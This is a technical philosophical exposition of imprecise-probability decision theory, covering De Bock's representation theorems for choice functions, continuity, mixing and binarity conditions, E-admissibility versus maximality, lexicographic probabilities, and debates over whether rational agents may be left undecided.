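De Bock calls the requirement about costs "perhaps the least intuitive component" of the definition and attributes this to the restriction to finite sets. If u is strictly desirable, so is u - ε for some ε > 0. The obvious requirement is therefore that, for every set A in K, K also contains the infinite set of all gambles u - ε with u in A and ε > 0. For the unfair coin, this set contains both sides of the even bet at every possible fee, and whatever the bias is, some fee is small enough to leave one side desirable. But K contains only finite sets, so the definition has to use assignments of costs instead.

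Three years later, De Bock (2023) presented a theory that allows infinite sets in *A Theory of Desirable Things*. The modeller can replace gambles with any kind of thing, such as pizzas, which count as desirable if a friend likes to eat them. The modeller also chooses the inference rule that replaces adding and scaling gambles. The main theorem extends the familiar one about lists of coherent opinions to sets of any size, using the infinite version of K3.

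One example shows what infinite sets add. For n = 1, 2, 3, ..., let the nth opinion accept every non-zero gamble that pays at least as much in each state as some non-negative multiple of (-1/n, 1). The infinite set of gambles (-1/n, 1) contains something desirable under each opinion. No finite subset does, because if m is the largest n that occurs in the subset, the opinions after the mth accept none of its gambles, whose possible losses are too large.

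The simple rule is a sufficient continuity condition once K may contain infinite sets in their own right. If K contained an infinite set only when it contained one of its finite subsets, the rule would amount to strong Archimedeanity, since a finite selection of fees has a smallest one, which would serve as the fixed cost. Let D be any opinion on the list. For every A in K, the set of all gambles u - ε with u in A and ε > 0 is also in K, so D contains one of them, and A therefore contains a gamble that is strictly desirable under D. We can then cut each opinion down to its strictly desirable gambles without changing K, and the reduced opinions correspond to lower previsions.

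De Bock does not take this step in the 2023 paper, which imposes no Archimedean axiom and leaves the connection with choice functions for later. The simpler rule relies on combining infinitely many sets at once, which Campbell-Moore doubts that agents can do. An infinite menu can also leave an agent with nothing to choose. If the options are sure payments of 1/2, 2/3, 3/4 and so on, each is worse than the next, so the agent rejects them all.

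Another worry is that nobody could observe an agent violating the condition. If there are finitely many states and positive gambles count as desirable, any finite record of choices that fits a coherent choice function also fits an Archimedean one. The agent who favours heads accepts (1, -1) and (-1, 1.01), but so does someone who puts p at 0.501. Accepting (-1, 1.001) rules out 0.501 but not 0.5001, and each further offer of this kind still leaves some value of p above 0.5. The condition is therefore an idealisation that makes real numbers sufficient for describing choices, which *Coherent and Archimedean choice in general Banach spaces* gives as the usual purpose of such conditions.

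Calling the agent who favours heads irrational would be harsh, and De Bock's reading of a rejection supports a milder verdict. On this reading, an agent who rejects u would pay a positive price to exchange it for some rival. An agent who would pay nothing for (1, -1) should therefore keep both the bet and the status quo open, but can still pick the bet on heads.

### The theorem without sure payments

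Subtracting a cost makes sense only if the options include sure payments. In *Coherent and Archimedean choice in general Banach spaces*, de Cooman drops this assumption and lets the options be elements of any Banach space, which is a vector space with a measure of distance and no missing limit points. One motivation is the horse lottery, an option that gives a lottery over prizes for each state. We compare two horse lotteries by subtracting one from the other. In each state the changes in the probabilities of the prizes add up to zero, so the only difference that is constant across states and prizes is zero.

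De Cooman's solution is to pick a positive option that stays positive under every sufficiently small change, and to use its multiples as prices. Picking a different one changes the numbers but not which options are desirable. Sets of strictly desirable options are then open, and superlinear functionals replace lower previsions. These functionals are superadditive and respect positive scaling.

The Archimedean condition in this setting requires that for every set A outside K there is a bounded superlinear functional that is positive somewhere on every set in K and nowhere on A. It involves no unknown costs, and for gambles it picks out the same K as De Bock's condition. The representation theorem then follows almost immediately, but only because the condition already refers to the functionals that the theorem is supposed to deliver. De Bock's version takes longer to state and to prove, but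 it derives the lower previsions from a claim about what an agent would pay.

De Cooman's version makes it easy to see what a few stated choices imply under continuity. Any intersection of Archimedean collections is again Archimedean, so if at least one lower prevision is compatible with the agent's statements, there is a smallest Archimedean K that contains them. This K consists of the sets in which every compatible lower prevision gives at least one gamble a positive value.

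## The conditions that yield E-admissibility, maximality and expected utility

Families of lower previsions generate E-admissibility, maximality and many rules between the two. De Bock obtains E-admissibility by adding a mixing condition to an Archimedean choice function, and maximality by adding binarity instead. Both conditions are stated in terms of choices, without mentioning probabilities. Imposing both leaves only expected utility with a single probability.

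### Mixing

A saver with money in the bank could move it into shares in an umbrella maker or an ice-cream maker. The saver has no idea what the weather will be and leaves the money in the bank. Then a fund appears that splits its money equally between the two shares and will beat the bank in any weather, and the saver moves the money into it. These choices violate mixing, which requires a saver who rejects the bank when the fund is available to reject it also when only the two shares are available, because the fund is a mixture of them.

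*Lexicographic choice functions* tests the condition with two gambles on a coin toss, (2, -1) and (-1, 2). An agent who knows nothing about the coin and uses maximality keeps the status quo when these are the only alternatives, because each gamble can lose. If their average, (0.5, 0.5), is also available, the agent rejects the status quo because the average is a sure gain.

For desirable gamble sets, the condition requires that if B is in K, A is a subset of B, and every gamble in B is a sum of positive multiples of gambles in A, then A is also in K. In the example, let B contain the two bets and their sum, (1, 1). Every coherent K contains B, because (1, 1) is a sure gain, so a mixing agent must hold that at least one of the two bets is desirable. De Bock and de Cooman prove that, for a coherent K, restricting the sums to weighted averages makes no difference. They add that "unmixing" would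 be a better name when the focus is on rejection, because a rejected option must stay rejected when mixtures are removed.

E-admissibility always satisfies mixing. Expectation under a single probability is linear, so a positive combination of gambles can have a positive expectation only if at least one of the gambles does.

Maximality may reject an option only after a mixture of the other options is added to the menu, even when the agent knows something about the coin. In *Coherent Choice Functions under Uncertainty*, Seidenfeld, Schervish and Kadane let the probability of heads lie between 0.25 and 0.75 and offer a bet that pays 1 on heads, a bet that pays 1 on tails, and a sure 0.4. Maximality keeps the sure payment, because each bet has an expectation of only 0.25 at one end of the range. But a mixture that gives each bet a weight between 0.4 and 0.6 pays more than 0.4 on heads and on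 tails, and adding such a mixture to the menu makes maximality reject the sure payment. E-admissibility rejects it on both menus. Seidenfeld (2015), in *Three degrees of Imprecise Probability [IP] Theory* calls such an option "never Bayes but never beaten", because it is best under no probability, yet no single rival beats it.

### Binarity

A choice function is binary if an option is chosen from a set exactly when it would be chosen against each rival alone. A hiring panel that keeps every candidate whom at least one panellist ranks first can violate this condition. For example, one panellist ranks Ann first, Cleo second and Bob third, and the other ranks them in reverse. The panel keeps Cleo against Ann alone because the second panellist prefers Cleo, and against Bob alone because the first does. When all three apply, the panel drops Cleo because nobody ranks Cleo first, so its choices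 are not binary.

A coherent choice function satisfies alpha, which gives one half of binarity: an option chosen from the full menu is also chosen against each rival alone. The converse follows from gamma. Since alpha and binarity together imply gamma, binarity and gamma are equivalent for coherent choice functions.

The panel's situation arises with a coin whose probability of heads, p, is either 0.4 or 0.6, when the options are the status quo, (-1, 1) and (1, -1). The bets have expectations 0.2 and -0.2 at p = 0.4, and the reverse at p = 0.6. E-admissibility keeps the status quo against either bet alone but rejects it when both are available. Maximality keeps it whether one bet or both are available.

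### The theorems and why they hold

De Bock proves three results:

- A choice function is Archimedean and mixing if and only if it is E-admissibility for some non-empty set of probabilities.
- It is Archimedean and binary if and only if it is maximality for some non-empty set of probabilities.
- It is Archimedean, mixing and binary if and only if it maximises expected utility under one probability.

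In each of the first two results, the largest suitable set contains every probability that gives a positive expectation to at least one gamble in each desirable gamble set.

The first result relies on mixing, which forces every member of the family to be linear. For example, a member with p from 0.3 to 0.6 gives (10, -5) a highest buying price of -0.5 and a lowest selling price of 4. Buying this gamble at 1 means accepting (9, -6), and selling it at 2 means accepting (-8, 7). The two together pay (1, 1), so mixing puts {(9, -6), (-8, 7)} in K. But the member gives these gambles lower previsions of -1.5 and -2, so it cannot belong to a family that generates K.

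The argument works whenever a member has a gap between its buying and selling prices for some gamble. Buying the gamble at one price in the gap and selling it at a higher one gives a sure gain, but the member supports neither transaction. Only members without such gaps remain, and these are the linear previsions. A family of linear previsions generates E-admissibility.

To prove the second result, we pool the credal sets of all the members. Any option that the family keeps is maximal for the pooled set, so only the converse needs binarity. If u is maximal for the pooled set, then for each rival v, some pooled probability makes u at least as good as v, and the member whose credal set contains that probability gives v - u a lower prevision of at most zero. The agent therefore keeps u against each rival alone and, because its choices are binary, also keeps u on the full menu.

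An agent who satisfies both mixing and binarity has no gap between buying and selling prices. Mixing implies that at least one of (9, -6) and (-8, 7) is desirable to the agent, and binarity then requires a specific one of them to be desirable. The agent must therefore be willing either to buy (10, -5) at 1 or to sell it at 2. The same holds for any gamble and any two prices, however close, so every gamble has a single fair price and the agent has a single probability.

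De Bock also shows directly that the two rules never coincide for a set with more than one probability. If the set contains 0.4 and 0.6, they differ on a menu of the status quo, (0.6, -0.4) and (-0.4, 0.6). The two bets have expectations p - 0.4 and 0.6 - p, which add up to 0.2, so at every p one of them is at least 0.1 and E-admissibility rejects the status quo. Maximality keeps it, because the first bet has expectation zero at p = 0.4 and the second has expectation zero at p = 0.6. For any two different probabilities, some gamble has different expectations under them, and we can build the same kind of menu from the status quo, buying the gamble at the lower expectation, or selling it at the higher one.

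Under expected utility, several options can stay in the choice set only if they have equal expected utility. If an agent with an Archimedean choice function is ever undecided, rather than merely indifferent, that choice function must therefore violate mixing or binarity.

### What the choices reveal about the set

Suppose one agent thinks that p is either 0.4 or 0.6, and another allows every value from 0.4 to 0.6. If both use maximality, they choose alike on every menu, because adding the values in between never changes which options maximality allows.

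Under E-admissibility, the two agents choose differently from the menu containing the status quo, (-1, 1) and (1, -1). The first rejects the status quo, as above. The second keeps all three options, because they all have expectation 0 at p = 0.5. The difference does not depend on an exact tie. If both bets carry a fee of 0.1, the first agent still rejects the status quo and the second still keeps it, now because it is strictly better than both bets at p = 0.5, where each bet has expectation -0.1.

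Seidenfeld and colleagues generalise this test to any finite number of states. To test whether an agent's set contains the probability (0.5, 0.3, 0.2), one can offer the agent a sure 0.2 along with three bets, which pay 0.4 only in the first state, 2/3 only in the second and 1 only in the third. Under (0.5, 0.3, 0.2), every option has an expectation of 0.2. Any other probability makes some state more likely, so the bet on that state has an expectation above 0.2. The agent therefore keeps the sure payment exactly when the set contains (0.5, 0.3, 0.2). Such a menu exists for every probability, so E-admissibility distinguishes any two sets.

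Pairwise comparisons do not reveal the gaps in a set, and Seidenfeld points out that they also fail to distinguish some convex sets that differ only on their boundaries.

### The axioms of 2010

De Bock's theorem on E-admissibility had a predecessor in the axioms that Seidenfeld and colleagues published in 2010. Their options are horse lotteries, and their menus may be infinite as long as they are closed. They adapted four axioms for expected utility that Frank Anscombe and Robert Aumann published in 1963. One set of options ranks below another if the agent rejects everything in the first when the two menus are combined. The axioms are then as follows:

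1. An option that the agent rejects stays rejected when the menu grows, and when other rejected options disappear.
2. The ranking of two sets does not change when we mix every option in both with the same third option in the same proportion. An option that the agent rejects when all mixtures are available is also rejected from the original menu.
3. If each set in one sequence ranks below its counterpart in another, and the sequences converge to B and A, then B ranks below everything that A ranks below, and A ranks above everything that B ranks above.
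4. Removing an option that another available option weakly dominates never rescues a different rejected option, and neither does replacing an option with one that weakly dominates it.

The second half of axiom 2 is the mixing condition. The third axiom is a continuity condition. Like De Bock's, it allows sets that are not closed, such as the set of every p except 0.5.

Seidenfeld and colleagues consider rules that start from a fixed set of pairs, each consisting of a probability and a utility function, and keep exactly the options that maximize expected utility under at least one pair. They prove that every such rule satisfies the axioms. Conversely, if there are at least three prizes, any choice function that satisfies the axioms can be represented by a set of such pairs, but the utilities may be only almost state-independent. This means that for every ε > 0, some pair in the set values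 each prize the same, to within ε, across states whose total probability is at least 1 - ε. Seidenfeld and colleagues also give a sufficient condition for all the pairs to share one state-independent utility function.

The proof starts from David Pearce's 1984 theorem that if no probability makes an option best, some mixture of the options on the menu beats it in every state by at least a fixed margin. The axioms then require the agent to reject that option, so every option the agent keeps is best under some probability. The rest of the proof uses test menus like the one above to find probabilities that explain the agent's choices on all menus at once.

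De Bock's version assumes that payoffs are already in units of utility, so the set contains only probabilities and the complication about states does not arise. De Bock's other conditions still give a family of lower previsions without mixing. Seidenfeld and colleagues have no theorem for that case.

### Mixing without continuity

The previous section described an agent who regards a coin as exactly fair but prefers to win on heads when expectations tie. This agent satisfies mixing but not continuity. The agent first compares expectations using 0.5 as the probability of heads and, only if they are equal, compares them again using 1. A lexicographic probability system is a finite list of probabilities used in this way, where each one breaks ties left by the earlier ones, much as a dictionary orders words by their second letters when the first letters match.

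A probability later in the list matters only when the options have equal expectations under all the earlier ones, however large the stakes. With three states, suppose the first probability is (0.5, 0.5, 0) and the second is (0, 0, 1). The agent accepts the gamble (0.01, 0, -1000), because its expectation under the first probability is 0.005. The agent also prefers (1, -1, 1) to the status quo, because its expectation is 0 under the first probability and 1 under the second. The agent therefore treats the third state as infinitely less likely than the others, but not as impossible.

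*Lexicographic choice functions* proves that, with finitely many states and every positive gamble desirable, a binary choice function is mixing exactly when one such system generates it. Every state must have a positive probability somewhere in the system's list. For a coin, there are three systems for each p strictly between 0 and 1: one leaves ties open, one breaks them in favour of heads and one in favour of tails. For p = 0 and p = 1 there is only one system each, because requiring positive gambles to be desirable already settles the ties.

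The proof again uses two gambles that add up to a sure gain, here u and ε - u for any gamble u and any ε > 0. A binary, mixing agent must find one of them desirable, so the agent's buying and selling prices coincide, which gives the first probability. The agent may still prefer some of the gambles whose expectation under this probability is zero, and repeating the argument for those gives a second probability. Each step reduces the dimension of the remaining space of gambles by one, so the list needs at most one probability per state.

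De Bock and de Cooman extend the result to agents whose choices do not reduce to pairwise comparisons. They prove that a coherent K is mixing exactly when it is the intersection of a set of mixing binary models. In the setting above, each of these models is a lexicographic probability system, and the agent keeps an option if at least one system ranks no other option above it. Under continuity, each system reduces to its first probability, and the rule is again E-admissibility.

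This result depends on the axiom K3, which combines desirable gamble sets. In *Lexicographic choice functions without archimedeanicity*, Van Camp, Miranda and de Cooman use an older list of axioms that lacks K3 and construct a mixing choice function that no set of lexicographic systems generates. For every ε > 0, their agent rejects the status quo when the alternatives are (-1, 1 + ε) and (1, -2), or (-1, 1) and (1, -2 + ε); the agent keeps it when they are (-1, 1) and (1, -2).

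With K3, the first two rejections imply the third when ε is below 1/2. If (-1, 1) or (1, -2) is picked as the desirable gamble from a stated set, the conclusion holds or the pick is contradictory. The only other pick is (-1, 1 + ε) with (1, -2 + ε). Their sum is (0, -1 + 2ε), so this pick is also contradictory.

### Should choice go beyond pairs?

Bradley thinks that a rule is no more rational for satisfying mixing or for depending on more than comparisons between pairs, and prefers maximality, which satisfies gamma. Seidenfeld and colleagues think that comparisons between pairs lose information that matters. Their main example concerns a patient who may have an allergy. Treatment T1 has value 1 if the patient is not allergic, T2 has value 1 if the patient is, and each has value 0 otherwise. Under T3 the doctor gives T2 if the day is sunny and T1 if it is cloudy, and the value is reduced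 by 0.01.

One expert puts the probability of an allergy at 0.4 and of sunshine at 0.2. The other puts them at 0.6 and 0.8. Both regard the allergy and the weather as independent.

| Option | Expectation, expert 1 | Expectation, expert 2 | Expectation, average of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| T1 | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.50 |
| T2 | 0.40 | 0.60 | 0.50 |
| T3 | 0.55 | 0.55 | 0.55 |

If the set contains only the two experts' probabilities, E-admissibility rejects T3. Seidenfeld and colleagues think this is right, because the experts agree that the weather is irrelevant to the treatment and that paying to consult it is a waste. If the set also contains the average, in which allergy and sunshine are correlated, E-admissibility keeps T3. Maximality keeps T3 in both cases, since each expert prefers it to one of the other treatments.

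The example shows that E-admissibility, unlike maximality, can respect a shared judgement of independence. It is less clear that the agent should reject T3. The second expert thinks sunshine four times as likely as the first does, so a sunny day is evidence that the second expert is right. The second expert also thinks an allergy more likely, so an agent who gives each expert some chance of being right learns something useful from the weather. Rejecting T3 makes sense if the agent's own opinion is unsettled between the two views and there is no further fact about which is correct, which is how Levi understood indeterminate belief.

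Bradley calls mixing "an odd requirement of rationality". When an agent has to choose from a short menu, it seems irrelevant that an option would be a bad choice from a longer one. In general this is right. A sure payment of 4 is a bad choice when a sure 5 is available, but that is no reason to reject it when the 5 is gone. Defenders of mixing can reply that a mixture differs from the sure 5 because the agent can produce it without being offered it. An agent who can choose (1, 0) or (0, 1) can toss a fair coin between them and expect 0.5 in every state, so taking a sure 0.4 gives up 0.1 in expectation. Seidenfeld and colleagues use Pearce's theorem to argue that keeping an option that is best under no probability leaves an agent open to the same kind of criticism as setting prices that guarantee a loss.

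The reply depends on the agent being able to randomise without penalty. If the agent can, the mixtures are in effect on the menu, and maximality also rejects the sure 0.4. Bradley's objection still applies when the agent cannot randomise.

Randomising does not support rejecting T3 either. No mixture of T1 and T2 has an expectation above 0.5 according to both experts, while T3 has 0.55 according to each. The argument from randomising therefore supports E-admissibility only for convex sets, whereas the argument from independence requires a non-convex set. To defend the rule for every set of probabilities, Seidenfeld and colleagues must rely on the principle that an option is acceptable only if it is best according to some opinion in the set.

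## Whether a rational agent may be left undecided

De Bock's theorems determine which options an agent rejects, but not what the agent may do with the options that remain. Two people who use the same choice function can disagree about that, and about whether a rational agent should ever be left undecided.

### Four readings of a choice set

On the strong interpretation of a choice set, the agent endorses every option in it as equally good, while on the weak interpretation the agent endorses only rejecting the options outside it. Bradley compares the weak interpretation to a vegetarian crossing every meat dish off a menu. The remaining dishes need not be equally good, and the vegetarian may dislike some of them. The rule gives sufficient conditions for an acceptable choice on the strong interpretation, but only necessary conditions on the weak one.

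Sen's condition beta shows when the strong reading fails. If two options are equally good, a decision rule should either keep both or reject both when the menu grows. Maximality keeps both of the gambles (10, 0) and (0, 10) on a coin of unknown bias. If we add (11, 1), it rejects (10, 0), which pays 1 less in each state, but still keeps (0, 10). So the first two gambles were not equally good. Bradley thinks they are good in different ways, like a fast racing car that wins head to head and a more manoeuvrable one that wins when other cars are on the track. Expected utility with a single probability always satisfies beta, because it measures every option on one scale.

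Rinard (2015), in *A Decision Theory for Imprecise Probabilities*, questions the assumption that every option is either permissible or impermissible. The proposal borrows from supervaluationism, a theory of vague words. Someone with a little hair may count as bald on some reasonable ways of drawing the line and not on others. Supervaluationists call a statement determinately true if it is true on all of them. Rinard treats each probability in the credal set as one way of drawing the line between permissible and impermissible options. An option is determinately permissible if it is permissible under every probability in the set, and determinately impermissible if it is permissible under none. If it is permissible under only some of them, it is indeterminate whether the option is permissible.

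Suppose an event's probability p lies between 0.5 and 0.8 inclusive, and the agent can either keep the status quo or take the bet (1, -1), which gains 1 if the event occurs and loses 1 otherwise. The bet's expectation, 2p - 1, is never negative, so the bet is permissible at every p in this range. The status quo is permissible only at p = 0.5. E-admissibility therefore permits both options without distinguishing them. On Rinard's view, the bet is determinately permissible, but it is indeterminate whether the status quo is. Both views rule out the same options, since an option is determinately impermissible exactly when it is not E-admissible.

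Finally, a rule may let the agent choose nothing. One such rule allows an option only if it is at least as good as every rival under every probability. If p lies between 0.3 and 0.6, the agent chooses (1, 1) over the status quo. If we add (10, -5), whose expectation runs from -0.5 to 4, the agent chooses nothing, because (1, 1) and (10, -5) are each better under some probabilities. Gerasimou's *Rational indecisive choice* characterises two rules that allow an empty choice, and uses one to explain why people in experiments choose more readily from small menus than from large ones.

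An empty choice set conflicts with De Bock and de Cooman's reading of a rejection, since the agent would be claiming that for every option on the menu, the same menu contains a better one. But an agent who defers isn't rejecting the options. Deferring has consequences, such as lost time or keeping what one already has, so we can put it on the menu as another option. The agent may then be undecided about whether to defer.

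### Why imprecise beliefs lead to indecision

Every agent with an Archimedean choice function is undecided on some menu, unless the agent maximises expected utility under a single probability. This follows from the representation theorem, and menus of two options are enough to show it.

Take any family of lower previsions that generates the choice function, and any gamble f. Let a be the infimum of the lower previsions that the members give f, and b the supremum of their upper previsions. Offer the agent f at a price μ, so that the choice is between f - μ and the status quo:

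- The agent keeps the status quo exactly when some member L has L(f) ≤ μ, because L(f - μ) = L(f) - μ.
- The agent keeps f - μ exactly when some member has an upper prevision of f that is at least μ, because the lower prevision of μ - f is μ minus the upper prevision of f.

If a is below b, we can pick a price μ strictly between them. Some member then has a lower prevision of f below μ, and some member, perhaps a different one, has an upper prevision above μ. The agent therefore keeps both f - μ and the status quo. Adding a small bonus δ to f - μ amounts to lowering the price to μ - δ, and adding it to the status quo amounts to raising the price to μ + δ. If δ is small enough, both prices are still between a and b and the agent still keeps both options, so the agent is undecided rather than facing a tie.

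Now suppose that a = b for every gamble. Each member's lower and upper previsions lie between a and b, so they are equal and the member is linear. The members also agree with each other, so the family consists of one linear prevision. The agent then maximises expected utility, and adding δ to one of several tied options makes it the only choice.

With p between 0.3 and 0.6, the expected value of the gamble (10, -5) ranges from a = -0.5 to b = 4. At a price of 1, the agent is undecided between (9, -6) and the status quo, and stays undecided if we improve the gamble by less than 1.5 or the status quo by less than 3. Indecision shrinks as the probabilities in the agent's set get closer together. If the set contains just 0.45 and 0.46, the agent is undecided about the bet (1, 0) only at prices from 0.45 to 0.46, and adding more than 0.01 to either option always makes one of them preferable.

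Someone who thinks that rational agents are never undecided must therefore insist on a single probability or give up one of De Bock's conditions. Giving up continuity gains little, because it only adds agents who break ties in expected utility with further probabilities. Γ-maximin always reaches a verdict, but it gives up translation invariance, so its verdict depends on what the agent already holds. With p between 0.3 and 0.6, it rejects (9, -6) in favour of the status quo, since the bet's lowest expectation is -1.5. If we add (-9, 6) to both options, the bet becomes the status quo and the status quo becomes (-9, 6), whose lowest expectation is -3. Γ-maximin now selects what was originally the bet.

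### Thin evidence

In *Subjective Probabilities Should Be Sharp*, Elga argues that rational agents need precise probabilities even when the evidence seems too unspecific to support them. In his example, a stranger pulls a tube of toothpaste, a live jellyfish and a travel-sized tube of toothpaste out of a bag, and the question is how probable it is that the next object will be another tube of toothpaste. According to *Imprecise Credences and Acceptance* (2022), Elga, White and Dorr all object to imprecise beliefs because they see no plausible rule for acting on them. Their objection therefore concerns choice and doesn't depend on the evidence supporting a precise number.

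Bayesians who require a single probability often say that an agent reluctant to name one has a precise opinion but cannot measure it. Levi (1985), in *Imprecision and Indeterminacy in Probability Judgment*, thinks that this misdescribes many cases. An agent may refuse to name a number because they clearly judge that any number would be "unwarranted and arbitrary" on the available evidence. Perfect self-knowledge would not supply a number, and Levi says that even superhuman agents should sometimes have indeterminate beliefs. Weirich, in *Rational Choice Using Imprecise Probabilities and Utilities*, similarly argues that reflection cannot make up for missing information. Walley concludes that where information is scarce, we cannot expect even careful reasoning to single out one best choice.

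Levi's example is an urn, due to Daniel Ellsberg, with 30 red balls and 60 that are black or yellow in unknown proportions. The agent first chooses between winning 100 on red and winning 100 on black, and then, as a separate problem, between winning 100 on "red or yellow" and winning 100 on "black or yellow". The probability of red is 1/3, but the probability b of black can be anything from 0 to 2/3. If we treat the payoffs as utilities, the expectations are:

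| Bet | Expectation | Range |
|---|---|---|
| red | 33.3 | 33.3 |
| black | 100b | 0 to 66.7 |
| red or yellow | 100 - 100b | 33.3 to 100 |
| black or yellow | 66.7 | 66.7 |

Someone with a single probability who strictly prefers red to black must give black a probability b below 1/3, and must then prefer "red or yellow" to "black or yellow". Yet choosing red and then "black or yellow" seems reasonable, since these are the bets with known chances. Levi permits these choices because both bets are E-admissible in each problem. The agent chooses red without preferring it to black, so the choice does not commit them to "red or yellow" in the second problem.

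The principle of indifference, which gives equal probability to possibilities we cannot tell apart, may not supply the missing numbers. DiGiovanni (2025), in *Should you go with your best guess?*, recalls Bas van Fraassen's objection that the principle's answer can depend on how we describe the possibilities. For example, a factory makes cubes with sides between 0 and 1, and we know nothing else. The probability that a side is at most 1/2 is 1/2 if we spread probability evenly over side lengths, 1/4 if over face areas, and 1/8 if over volumes. An agent who finds none of these descriptions more natural than the others has no reason to prefer one answer. By the argument above, such an agent will be undecided about paying 0.3 for a bet that pays 1 if the side is at most 1/2.

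Hájek and Smithson (2012), in *Rationality and indeterminate probabilities*, offer a less familiar argument. The payoffs of the Pasadena game grow so that its expectation is undefined, and so is the expectation of any option with a positive probability of leading to the game. An open-minded agent shouldn't give the game probability zero, but any positive probability leaves her without an expectation to guide her choice. Hájek and Smithson suggest a lower probability of zero and a positive upper probability, which no single number can match. The problem doesn't arise for gambles, whose payoffs are bounded, so the argument adds little support for indecision in the present theory.

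A credal set has arbitrary features too. DiGiovanni imagines an agent whose probability for some claim runs from 0.45 to 0.65, and asks why it shouldn't run from 0.42 to 0.66 instead. DiGiovanni answers that the boundaries are vague and any exact interval is a simplification, but a less arbitrary one than an exact number. In support of this reply, an arbitrary boundary does less harm than an arbitrary exact probability. If we move a single probability from 0.49 to 0.51, an agent offered an even bet switches from one side to the other. If we move the end of an interval, some verdicts change from "take the bet" to "undecided" or back, but a small move never reverses a verdict.

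This still does not settle which probabilities to include. *What determines membership of the representor in the UEV model?*, a question posted on behalf of the AI model Claude, puts two standards to DiGiovanni. The set could contain every probability that the evidence does not exclude, or only those that some positive consideration supports. DiGiovanni accepts neither and advises forming opinions as a precise agent would, but including all the candidates whenever picking one seems arbitrary. This can still produce a precise number. If an urn contains a coin of bias 1 - x for every coin of bias x, the symmetry makes the probability of heads exactly 1/2 for a coin drawn from it. Beyond such cases, the standard relies on a sense of what is arbitrary, and careful people may differ about that.

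Precise beliefs may also be permissible without being required. *Imprecise Credences and Acceptance* credits Carr with the view that an agent may hold a precise probability even when the evidence is as thin as in the toothpaste case. If Carr is right, Levi was wrong to call such agents unreasonable, but showing that undecided agents are irrational would take the stronger claim that precise beliefs are required.

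### Having to act anyway

Critics of indecision point out that the agent must do something. In an example from Williams (2014), *Decision-Making Under Indeterminacy*, Alpha enters a machine, Omega comes out, and it is indeterminate whether they are the same person. Alpha cares only about Alpha's own welfare. If Alpha makes a small investment now, Omega will be rich. If Omega is Alpha, investing is worth 100 and refusing is worth 10. If not, investing is worth -100 and refusing is worth -90. Alpha can't do something indeterminate between investing and refusing, so Alpha must do one or the other.

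Williams looks for a model of the mind that would make inconstant behaviour rational, such as Alpha investing on one occasion and refusing an identical offer on another. In one version, agents remain uncertain and keep track of their actions so that these don't conflict over time. In the other, agents make up their minds arbitrarily when they have to act. Either way, being forced to act does not show that the agent had a precise opinion beforehand.

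Whoever invests acts as if the chance of being Omega were at least 0.1, but a critic cannot infer from this one choice that the agent has a precise probability. An undecided agent's choices need not all fit one probability, as in Ellsberg's two problems. Small improvements also affect an undecided agent differently from an agent with a precise opinion. DiGiovanni's main example is the claim that pausing AI development would reduce existential risk, the risk of human extinction or a comparable catastrophe. Suppose an agent's probability for this ranges from 0.45 to 0.65, and an open letter in favour of a pause grows from 34,000 signatures to 40,000. The agent may treat the new signatures as slight evidence and raise every probability in the range a little. The lowest is still below 0.5, so the agent remains undecided, whereas an agent whose probability had been exactly 0.5 would now favour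 the pause.

DiGiovanni also distinguishes the number a person would give if forced from what the person believes, so someone who would say 0.55 need not believe it. When expected consequences leave several options open, the person can choose among them for other reasons.

Several critics whom DiGiovanni quotes defend precision on practical grounds. Shulman says that coarser beliefs lead to worse decisions and predictions. Lewis says that withholding judgement does worse than guessing if tentative guesses point towards the truth at all. DiGiovanni replies that "worse" needs a standard, and that the usual standard, expected utility, already presupposes a single probability. This reply works well against claims about decisions but less well against claims about predictions, because we can score forecasts against what happened. Skilled forecasters' precise forecasts of geopolitical events do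 considerably better than chance.

DiGiovanni has three replies about forecasting:

- An imprecise forecast isn't a random one, so beating chance doesn't show that precise forecasts beat imprecise ones.
- Success in one domain may not carry over to another. Philip Tetlock, who studied these forecasters, writes that there is no evidence that anyone can predict geopolitics or economics ten years ahead, beyond the obvious.
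- A record that justifies two decimal places doesn't justify five, and decisions about rare events can depend on the fifth.

The record shows that people with regular feedback can know more than they feel entitled to claim. They should probably use narrow credal sets in areas where they have been successful. But the record doesn't show that they should use single numbers, or that anyone should where feedback is missing.

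### Permitting too much

Maximality permits some very poor choices, as Bradley's bets on a coin of unknown bias showed. A bet of 1 on heads in the next toss has expectation p, and a bet of 1 on ten heads in a row with a sure bonus ε has expectation p^10 + ε. With ε = 0.01 they compare as follows:

| p | Bet on one head | Bet on ten heads, with the bonus |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.01 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.011 |
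| 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.359 |
| 0.999 | 0.999 | 1.00004 |
| 1 | 1 | 1.01 |

The bet on ten heads is better only if p is below about 0.01 or above about 0.9989. Between those values, it is worse by as much as 0.69. Yet maximality and E-admissibility both keep this almost dominated bet, however small ε is.

Bradley concludes that maximality is a necessary but not a sufficient condition on rational choice. Taking an option that maximality rejects is a mistake, but taking one that it keeps may be a mistake too. The stricter rules that Bradley examines all have some other flaw, and Bradley suspects that no rule for imprecise beliefs supports the strong reading of a choice set. Rinard's classification doesn't separate the two bets either. The bet on one head is worse at p = 0, so not every probability permits it, and the permissibility of both bets is indeterminate.

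Ruling out extreme values of p removes the problem for coins, but there are decisions in which nobody can rule out the extremes.

Choosing between charities may be such a case. DiGiovanni discusses an argument in which Andreas Mogensen compares the Against Malaria Foundation, which distributes bed nets, with the Make-A-Wish Foundation, which grants sick children's wishes. Bed nets save lives, which may increase population growth. That growth could strain natural resources, reduce the number of wild animals, and speed up innovation and economic growth, with further effects for centuries. Some reasonable ways of weighing these effects favour bed nets and others favour granting wishes, so maximality permits a donation to either. Some philosophers consider this absurd enough to discredit imprecise beliefs.

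Suppose a donation does good worth 1 in the near term, and the expected value of its distant effects ranges from -100 to 100, depending on which probability is used. The total then ranges from -99 to 101, so the agent is undecided about whether donating is better than doing nothing. For a charity that does ten times as much near-term good and has the same distant effects, the total ranges from -90 to 110, and the agent is still undecided. Donating is better under every probability only when the near-term good is worth more than 100.

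DiGiovanni replies that maximality gives clear guidance about ordinary goals, since under every plausible probability it is safer to use the pavement than to wander blindly in the road. If it gives no guidance when the goal is to improve the whole future, the problem may lie with the goal. DiGiovanni also calls it motivated reasoning to adopt precise beliefs because imprecise ones have unwelcome implications. DiGiovanni adds that people have other reasons for choosing, such as a duty to oppose atrocities happening now or a rule against doing certain kinds of harm, and that they could also put their effort into working out how to decide under such uncertainty.

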